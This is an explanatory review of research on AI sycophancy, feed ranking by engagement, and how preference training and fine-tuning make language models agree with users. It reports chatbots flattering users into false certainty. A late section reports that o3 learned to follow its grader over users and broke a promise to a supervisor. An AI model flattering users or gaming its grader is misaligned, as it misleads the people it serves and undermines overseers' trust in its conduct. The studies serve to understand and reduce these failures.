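The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, defined as the share of replies that were sycophantic instead of impartial. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened to half of the users when all replies were. The other half became just as sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, made fewer users sure of the false answer, so falsehood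 alone does not explain the effect.

Limiting the chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer but did not prevent them, because a truthful chatbot can still favor the user's view. In the table, when a user says "dangerous", a truthful chatbot whose replies are sycophantic half the time supports that view 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot.

In Chandra and colleagues' model, warning the user also made spiralling much less common. The warned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is from its replies. When the chatbot could invent claims, this user spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot only if between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user recognised the sycophancy and discounted its replies.

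A truthful chatbot was more effective at misleading a warned user than one that invented claims. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selecting among true facts is harder to detect than inventing claims.

Someone can know about a slant, reason perfectly and still be misled. Chandra and colleagues compare this with a result from economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without evidence, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows this, correctly concludes that anyone implicated is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60. The judge's beliefs are right on average, but the prosecutor has arranged for more defendants to reach the 50% threshold.

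Perfect reasoning still limits how often the warned user can be misled. A person who understands their source and is 99% sure of something should be wrong about one time in a hundred. So, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy that the warned user considers possible, no more than about 1% of conversations can end in such a spiral. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user. The title's claim about ideal reasoners is therefore true, but the large effects depend on a user who is wrong about the chatbot.

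The simulation leaves out two things that would help a real person. Each simulated reply contains one claim, whereas an ordinary chatbot often mentions points on both sides. The simulated user hears from nobody else for 100 rounds. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) also points out this gap in earlier models. In the mathematical model of *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), outside evidence can reverse a delusion if it is strong and authentic enough. The evidence might have to be very strong, since bringing Chandra and colleagues' user back from 99% to even odds would take evidence 99 times more likely if vaccines were safe than if they were dangerous.

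### Users who expect some flattery

In an appendix, Conlon and Schwardmann give a model of how slanted advice can still bring people's choices closer together. Two people have to estimate a number. One starts high and the other low. The chatbot has some evidence of its own, s, and shifts its message by an amount β toward whichever side the user favours:

message = s + β for the high leaner, and s − β for the low leaner

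Users don't know β exactly, but they know its average, β̄, from experience. They subtract that much from the flattering side of the message before giving the rest a weight w, which is smaller if they are unsure how much the chatbot flatters. Advice then changes the gap between the two people by

change in gap = w × [2(β − β̄) − initial gap]

If the chatbot flatters as much as users expect, β − β̄ is zero and the gap shrinks. More flattery makes no difference as long as users expect it.

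In an invented example, the users start at 70 and 30, a gap of 40. The chatbot's evidence points to 50 and has a weight of 0.25.

| Slant (β) | What the chatbot tells each user | Final gap if users expect the slant | Final gap if they expect none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 12 | 62 and 38 | 30 | 36 |
| 20 | 70 and 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 30 | 80 and 20 | 30 | 45 |

The models differ mainly in whether users know how much the chatbot's evidence depends on what they told it. Batista and Griffiths' user and Chandra and colleagues' naive user both assume that it doesn't depend on this at all. Conlon and Schwardmann's user knows before the conversation starts how slanted the evidence usually is. Chandra and colleagues' warned user is in between, knowing that the evidence may be slanted but having only the conversation to judge this by.

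The table's last column also shows that even users who expect no flattery end up closer together unless the chatbot's answer is more extreme than their own. The chatbot in this model gives an estimate, so a user whose own estimate is 70 has a reason to lower it after hearing 62. In the other two models, the chatbot instead gives supporting evidence, and even mild evidence pushes a trusting user further in the same direction. Real chatbots do both. A person who asks about a tax bill gets a number, while a person who asks whether their partner is manipulative mostly gets reasons.

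### Do people make the allowance?

Conlon and Schwardmann's best evidence for discounting is that the default chatbot narrowed the gap more among frequent AI users than among less frequent users. Their model predicts the same difference for the more sycophantic chatbot, but that chatbot changed the gap by −0.03 standard deviations in both groups.

Among people who said they used AI for personal advice, the more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.11 standard deviations, while among everyone else it widened the gap by an estimated 0.07. With the default chatbot, the two groups did not differ significantly. Some experienced users may therefore be allowing for the chatbot's sycophancy, but the evidence is patchy.

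A more direct test is to tell people about the flattery and see whether it loses its effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel. The chatbot had been instructed to take their side. Some people saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For others, the banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. A comparison group saw no banner.

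Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither had a clear effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The estimated reductions in feeling right were 0.08 and 0.09, small enough to be due to chance, though reductions of about 0.2 were also consistent with the data. The drop in trust is hard to explain if people had already allowed for the flattery and learned nothing new from the warnings.

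This counts against the idea that people discount flattery once they know about it, at least in quarrels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warnings also failed to reduce overconfidence in political discussions. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who kept spiralling even after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. But a banner only warns users that flattery is possible. Conlon and Schwardmann's user needs to know how much to discount for it, and people may learn that only by using chatbots.

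People's ratings of chatbots do not suggest much suspicion of agreement either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports an experiment on opinion discussions in which participants trusted a chatbot designed to be objective less than an ordinary one, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Someone who discounted agreement should have found the objective chatbot at least as trustworthy. But the experiment with warnings showed that how much people say they trust a chatbot can differ from how much weight they give its advice.

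To learn the size of the slant, people have to find out when the chatbot was wrong. They can check its estimate of a tax bill when the real bill arrives, but they may never learn whether it was right about what their partner was thinking. People who can't check may judge a source by whether it agrees with them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites work by Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) showing that this leads people to trust like-minded sources too much if their own reasoning is even slightly biased.

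Cheng and Reshidi's model suggests that how people check answers could also encourage flattery. In it, a company wants its chatbot to seem as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the topics the company advertises. A reliable chatbot has good evidence, so its answers often differ greatly from what the user expected. A less reliable one can imitate this by exaggerating. But if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does better by moving some answers toward what the user already thinks, because users are less likely to catch those errors. If users checked every answer equally often, the chatbot would go back to exaggerating instead of becoming honest.

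## Why does a feed trained on clicks return people's impulses?

The company that runs a feed judges whether a post was a good choice by what the user does next, and people often react to posts they would rather not have seen. Users sometimes find out that a chatbot's answer was wrong, but a feed mostly gives them no answers to check.

### How a reply leads to more of the same

When someone opens X, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others from a search for posts similar to what they have reacted to before. The software removes duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A model then predicts how this person will react to each remaining post, and the software sorts the posts by the weighted sum described earlier.

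JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code X published in August 2026, lists the weights given to the model's predictions, which now number about sixty per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Each weight applies to the predicted probability of that action, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would hardly affect the score.

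In a hypothetical example, a woman who cares about her city's schools could see either of two posts. In one, a teacher she follows explains the school budget. In the other, a stranger claims that people who vote as she does don't care about children. If asked which she wanted to see, she would choose the teacher's post, but she would be more likely to reply to the stranger's.

| Prediction | Weight | Budget post | Points | Insulting post | Points |
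|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Seconds spent looking | 0.004 | 40 | 0.16 | 15 | 0.06 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.12 |
| Total | | | 0.31 | | 0.45 |

X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user does not follow by 0.75, which lowers the insulting post's score to 0.34, still higher than the budget post's. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the insulting post would score almost nothing and the budget post would easily outscore it.

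Suppose she replies to tell the stranger he is wrong. Her reply joins the history that the model uses to predict what she will do next. If the predicted chance of a reply to a similar post rises from 10% to 15%, that post will score 0.53 even after the discount. The model's predictions may all be accurate, but the scoring mistakenly treats a reply as a sign that she wanted the post.

### Chips and salad

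Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. Each post is worth v to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and the time spent on it would have been worth W elsewhere. After each post there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested. There is also a probability p that the post catches the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one whether or not the reflective self wants to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average,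 a session then has

posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers those they saw after they would have liked to leave. If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows the results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Chance of continued interest (q) | Moreishness (p) | Posts per session | Value to the user |
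|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.85 | None: the user stays away | 0 |

A platform that sees only session length cannot distinguish the first two rows, although the first user gets twice as much from the visit. If the platform then makes its content more moreish, sessions grow longer, which looks like success, but the user gets less and less out of them. Past a certain point the user quits, which would surprise anyone who had taken the long sessions as a sign of satisfaction.

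The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, so the failure can occur without greed. Maximising engagement still gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. To tell whether this is the case, a platform needs evidence besides users' behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a session how satisfied they are, or how long they had meant to stay. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish.

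The model assumes that the reflective self's wishes are what the user really wants. It also concerns how much people consume, so it can explain bias only if the impulsive self has different prejudices from the reflective self, as well as a stronger desire to consume.

### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this with favouritism toward people of one's own group. In the first experiment, 981 people each picked four films from strangers' recommendations. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that signalled race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while the rest had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty.

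People chose roughly 18% of the films recommended by someone outside their group. They chose films recommended by someone in their own group more often, by 1.4 percentage points without time pressure and 3.1 points with it. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the other algorithm ranked them about one place higher.

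In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no clear favouritism with or without time pressure, yet the algorithms still favoured their group, by 3.3 places when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones. An algorithm can show a lean that is too small to detect in the choices themselves, because it averages out much of their randomness and sorts by what remains. Glickman and Sharot's network similarly magnified a slight lean toward "sad". But hurrying made no detectable difference to these men's choices, so the difference between the two algorithms is weaker evidence for the theory than the first experiment's results.

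Agan and colleagues then looked at two rankings on Facebook. News Feed ordered friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users in a separate survey said they gave those decisions more thought. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post among the first 60 items in their feed. Of these, 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions.

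| Ranking | Country and definition of group | Advantage of own group (places) |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed | United States, race | 1.19 |
| People You May Know | United States, race | None detected; above 0.19 ruled out |
| News Feed | India, religion | 1.11 |
| People You May Know | India, religion | About 0.2, not significant |

These figures compare items that users had rated equally. In the United States, users' ratings showed no preference for posts by friends of their own race, so the feed had a bias that was absent from their ratings. Participants did not know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it, which makes it less likely that they were hiding a preference.

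The advantage for own-group posts was small, about one place in 60, but it was enough to lift the ones people wanted least above other posts in the next-higher quarter of their ratings. This suggests that the ranking followed people's stated wishes only loosely. The comparison between the two rankings cannot establish that speed caused the difference, because the rankings differ in many other ways. The ratings also measured different things, since for friend suggestions the researchers asked how familiar the person was, not how much the user wanted to add them.

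### Angry posts and what users said they wanted

For politics, the best comparison of engagement with stated wishes comes from Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

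The table compares the ranked tweets with the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings toward those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

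Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet users wanted its political tweets less than those in a chronological feed. People reported the feelings in the table right after reading each tweet, so those feelings may not have lasted. Most of the field experiments on feeds found little change in such feelings weeks later.

Milli and colleagues built a third list for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, of the roughly twenty they had rated. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other side. A feed based on what people say they want to see could therefore be closer to Pariser's filter bubble than one based on clicks.

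Agan and colleagues found that Facebook users, when they reflected, favoured friends of another race or religion more than the ranking did. The result on Twitter was nearly the reverse, as reflection reduced users' contact with political opponents. The most likely reason is that people feel entitled to avoid the other party even if they would be ashamed to avoid another race.

The Twitter result also depends on which tweets people were shown. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the twenty, so people may have been rejecting angry opponents rather than opponents in general. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the list was much less hostile and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

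### Did the users choose this themselves?

The political side of what people see in a feed largely reflects their own choices, such as whom to follow and whether to answer an insult, rather than the ranking. Facebook's newest-first feed contained about the same ratio of like-minded to opposing content as its ranked feed. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Solomon Messing argues that an analysis at the level of whole news sites had greatly overstated how much Facebook's ranking separates left from right. Later studies of YouTube also found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

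The objection is weaker for anger. The newest-first list in the Twitter study came entirely from accounts people had chosen to follow, and it contained much less anger than the ranked one. Users also rated the political tweets in the ranked list lower than those in the newest-first list, which is evidence against the possibility that they wanted the angriest posts from those accounts but had no way to ask for them.

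A later study of 715 X users had similar results. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers compared posts with each user's answers to a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that matched them. Posts from followed accounts did reflect users' values, according to a passage quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

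On Facebook, people's impulses seem to have favoured friends of their own race more strongly than the ranking did. For 104 of their American participants, Agan and colleagues recorded the last ten posts each person had liked, reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts people most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their feed and 59.9% of the ten they had last interacted with. The share rose by 5.8 percentage points from wishes to ranking and by another 9.4 from ranking to behaviour.

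So users' behaviour was more one-sided than the feed. But a ranking trained on that behaviour puts more content that matches it at the top, where people look first. In another of the researchers' film experiments, people who chose from a list ordered by the algorithm favoured their own group more than people who chose from a randomly ordered list did. The ranking also affects whom people follow. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to X's ranked feed began following accounts it had shown them.

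### What platforms changed in 2025 and 2026

X has replaced its ranking model but still ranks posts by engagement. In documentation updated in May 2026, X says it has removed every hand-written rule for relevance and most other rules of thumb. A model with the same basic design as Grok now learns relevance from what users liked, replied to and shared. It doesn't judge whether a post is good for the reader, which a chatbot might do if asked. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains why a new model may change little. Two different models trained on the same data usually behave more alike than two copies of one model trained on different data.

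The weights also matter, but X left them out when it first published the new code in January 2026, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. In the 2023 code, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. By August 2026 the ratio had fallen to ten, but X now raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other. That should favour conversations between friends, but an argument between friends would score just as well.

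Other companies have begun asking people what they want. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. On 10 June 2026, Instagram announced in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* that the tool covered the main feed, short videos and the Explore page. TikTok's similar tool offers broader categories, such as travel or current affairs.

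Controls like these help with topics, but someone who asks for more politics has not said whether they want explanations or insults. The controls also only work if people use them, and Social Media Today's *Instagram Rolls Out Algorithm Control Option to All English-Speaking Users* predicts that few will, though it offers no data.

The Stanford-led group made a browser extension that asks users about their values instead of topics and reorders their feeds to match. Ziv Epstein, one of its makers, warns that it could echo people's tastes. But a participant in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) who tried sliders for different values hoped they would bring up opposing views that did not appear "in such a monstrous way".

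To correct the feed, Agan and colleagues propose surveying a small sample of users and training a model to predict which kinds of post people click on more than they say they want. The platform would then rank those posts lower for everyone, including users who weren't surveyed. Without a survey, it could compare quick actions, such as pausing over a post, with slower ones, such as sharing an article after reading it to the end.

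In a two-month trial on Bluesky, researchers compared a feed ranked by engagement, a newest-first feed, and a feed that demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the last feed reduced exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform as much. But when Piccardi and colleagues' extension removed hostile posts from feeds on X, people clicked less, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Most social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they could lose revenue by removing hostile posts even if their users preferred it.

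## Why does training on people's approval teach models to agree?

People can prefer chatbot answers that agree with them even when they stop to think, and preference training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. This training may therefore not avoid the problem with clicks, even though a rater comparing two answers usually has more time to think than someone scrolling through a feed.

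### How a small preference grows

The reward model used in preference training gives each answer a score, r. The developers fit these scores to raters' choices between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time.

The developers then tune the chatbot toward high scores. With no other goal, it might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

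goal = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers have changed. A large β holds the chatbot close to its starting point. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a user has made a mistake, and the chatbot can either agree or correct it, this gives

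new odds of agreeing = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

where the reward gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting. With even starting odds, a gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. Agreement rises from 50% to about 88%, although raters preferred it only 55% of the time.

The table shows how often the chatbot agrees after tuning, with the same gap of 0.2.

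| β | Chatbot that agreed 50% of the time before | Chatbot that agreed 5% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 74% |

With β = 1, a chatbot that agreed with the mistake half the time before tuning ends up agreeing exactly as often as raters prefer agreement. With a smaller β, it exaggerates their preference, much as Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated a slight lean toward "sad". A chatbot that nearly always corrected the mistake before tuning changes much less unless β is very small.

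Real training only approximates this solution. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use it to work out when tuning makes a model more sycophantic (their β is the inverse of the one here). They show that the difference in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections can wrongly predict whether tuning will increase agreement. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is unusually charming and scores 0.6. Agreeing answers then average 0.06, less than corrections. With β = 1, tuning lowers agreement slightly, from 50% to 49.5%. With β = 0.1, it raises agreement to 94%, almost all of it in the charming answers. So tuning could make a model more sycophantic even if raters preferred corrections on average, provided they rated the best agreeing answers highly enough.

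### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took the first close look at raters' choices. They used GPT-4 to label 23 features of the answers in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected, then estimated how much each feature helped an answer win. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the example is realistic.

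Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a demanding test, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

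Human raters also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's message and could not look anything up. Some were probably fooled by a convincing answer, which is a different problem from enjoying agreement and would require better-informed raters.

More recent data suggest that the preference for agreement is weak and varies with who does the rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of comparisons between answers. Anthropic's came from paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena's from visitors who voted on models' answers on its website, and Community Alignment's from raters recruited in five countries to capture diverse values. A language model scored how much each answer agreed with the user.

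| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was justified, since raters in all three collections favoured agreement when the user had made a correct factual claim. But when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, agreeable answers still led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, while they trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

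Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own messages, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this, but the three collections differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings are risky to train on. OpenAI suspected that a reward based on them had weakened the restraints on flattery in GPT-4o.

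If users in the training data are mostly right, answers that agree with them will mostly win comparisons, and a reward model may learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the comparisons to test it.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed the chatbot's. For each question, they had a chatbot write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question without telling it which side to take, and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely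 to agree with the user on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less likely to on the rest.

Preference training can therefore both encourage and discourage agreement with users, which may explain some mixed results from Claude 2. As Anthropic trained the model by reinforcement learning, it became more likely to adjust its feedback to suit the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

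Developers also use language models as raters, which Shapira and colleagues see as a way to avoid inheriting human bias, but the instructions given to these models can bring the bias back. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking guides for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

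The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with 20 such guides, and other copies with guides that rewarded the opposite qualities. The first set agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies and the second in 36.9%, and the first copy did so more often in every pair. But the researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 at random, some guides made the model more agreeable and others less.

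### Learning what the grader rewards

On the account so far, training makes agreement more likely because agreement scored well. A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run that included no safety training.

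When a grader rewards helpfulness, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to help the user. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave the model false beliefs about what graders and users prefer. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewarded single quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred double ones. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the user.

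When the grader's wishes conflicted with those of the user or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law, later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did. The model's choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little during training. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

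If the same thing happens with human raters, a chatbot could flatter people in situations its training never covered, because it would have learned what raters like instead of a list of agreeable replies. This is still a guess, since Højmark and colleagues studied programming tasks with an automated grader, and they caution that a model may behave differently in ordinary conversation. Their models also followed the grader at the user's expense, so a model like that would flatter users only if it had learned that flattery earns reward.

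### Agreement before preference training

Preference training cannot be the whole explanation, because models already agree too much before it begins. Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage. Two tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and how often it chose the opinion that matched the user's, where 50% would be neutral. The third checked replies to personal questions for validation, evasiveness and unchallenged assumptions.

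| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
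| Personal questions | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The large increases on personal questions came with fine-tuning. OLMo 3's largest late increase was on matching opinions, and it came after preference training, in a stage that rewards verifiable answers.

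These results are good evidence that raters' preferences are not the only cause, or even the main one in these models. But other language models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the example text, so the new models could have learned raters' taste for agreement from it. Yang and colleagues could not check this because the companies behind the older models keep their training methods private.

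A second study of OLMo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. Yang and colleagues found smaller increases at that stage, of 2 to 4 points on each of their three tests. The studies used different tests, so their results may disagree less than they seem to.

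In some preference data, one model writes the preferred answers and another writes the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on data from different pairs of these models. They found that how sycophantic the trained models became depended on how much more sycophantic the model behind the preferred answers was than the one behind the rejected answers. As the title of their paper indicates, training can pass on sycophancy this way even when the answers are about neutral subjects. A developer could therefore make a model sycophantic even if nobody chose an agreeable answer over a correct one.

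Part of the sycophancy that fine-tuning adds may come from imitating polite writing. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each set of training data produced it. In all three models, the four highest-scoring sets were example conversations. These tended to contain personal, subjective writing with words such as "pleased" and "glad", while the lowest-scoring sets were drier and more factual. The models also saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning as in preference training. But cheerful writing might produce this pattern even when nobody is agreeing with a mistake, and the researchers did not retrain a model without the high-scoring data to see whether it became less sycophantic.

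Some of the tendency to agree appears before anyone has rated a model's writing. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which a suggested answer began to sway an earlier OLMo model within the first few billion tokens (fragments of text) of pretraining.

### When the user's claim is evidence

A model has a legitimate reason to be swayed by what a user says, since people are often right. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and the user picks the other one. If users get such questions right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the model's odds from 4 to

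4 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.7

or about 63%. It should become less sure but keep its answer. If it had been only 60% sure, it should switch, and if it had been 95% sure, it should hardly move. A model that treats the user's claim as evidence will therefore give up weakly held answers much more often than firmly held ones, and give more weight to a reliable source.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues ran this kind of test on 13 versions of models from five families (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). They compared the probabilities of the answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". For each question, they measured the lead of the model's original answer and how much the sentence reduced it. The answer can change to B only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead.

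Models that had only been pretrained already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. After later training, models still ranked the professor higher, and some responded more strongly to credible sources. So part of what looks like sycophancy may be a reasonable habit learned from ordinary writing, in which experts tend to be right. But the habit is crude, since mentioning an option without recommending it had at least half as much effect as a professor's endorsement.

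The models behaved differently when the user objected to an answer they had already given. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers no reason and no alternative. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every version with further training gave them up more often than the pretrained model it came from. When the user instead named a wrong answer, the fully trained OLMo 2 adopted it on every question it had been surest about, and the fully trained Llama and Mistral models did so on nearly all of theirs, which weighing the evidence cannot explain. Among the fully trained models, only Qwen2.5 remained much less likely to change its answer when it had been sure.

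The difference between the two behaviours helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. Studies that put the user's opinion in the question found sycophancy in pretrained models, while studies that argued with the model after it answered found that later training had added it. In both model families where the researchers could examine fine-tuning separately, the models gave way to objections after that stage. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. These results come from fairly small models answering with a single letter, and models that reason at length before replying may behave differently.

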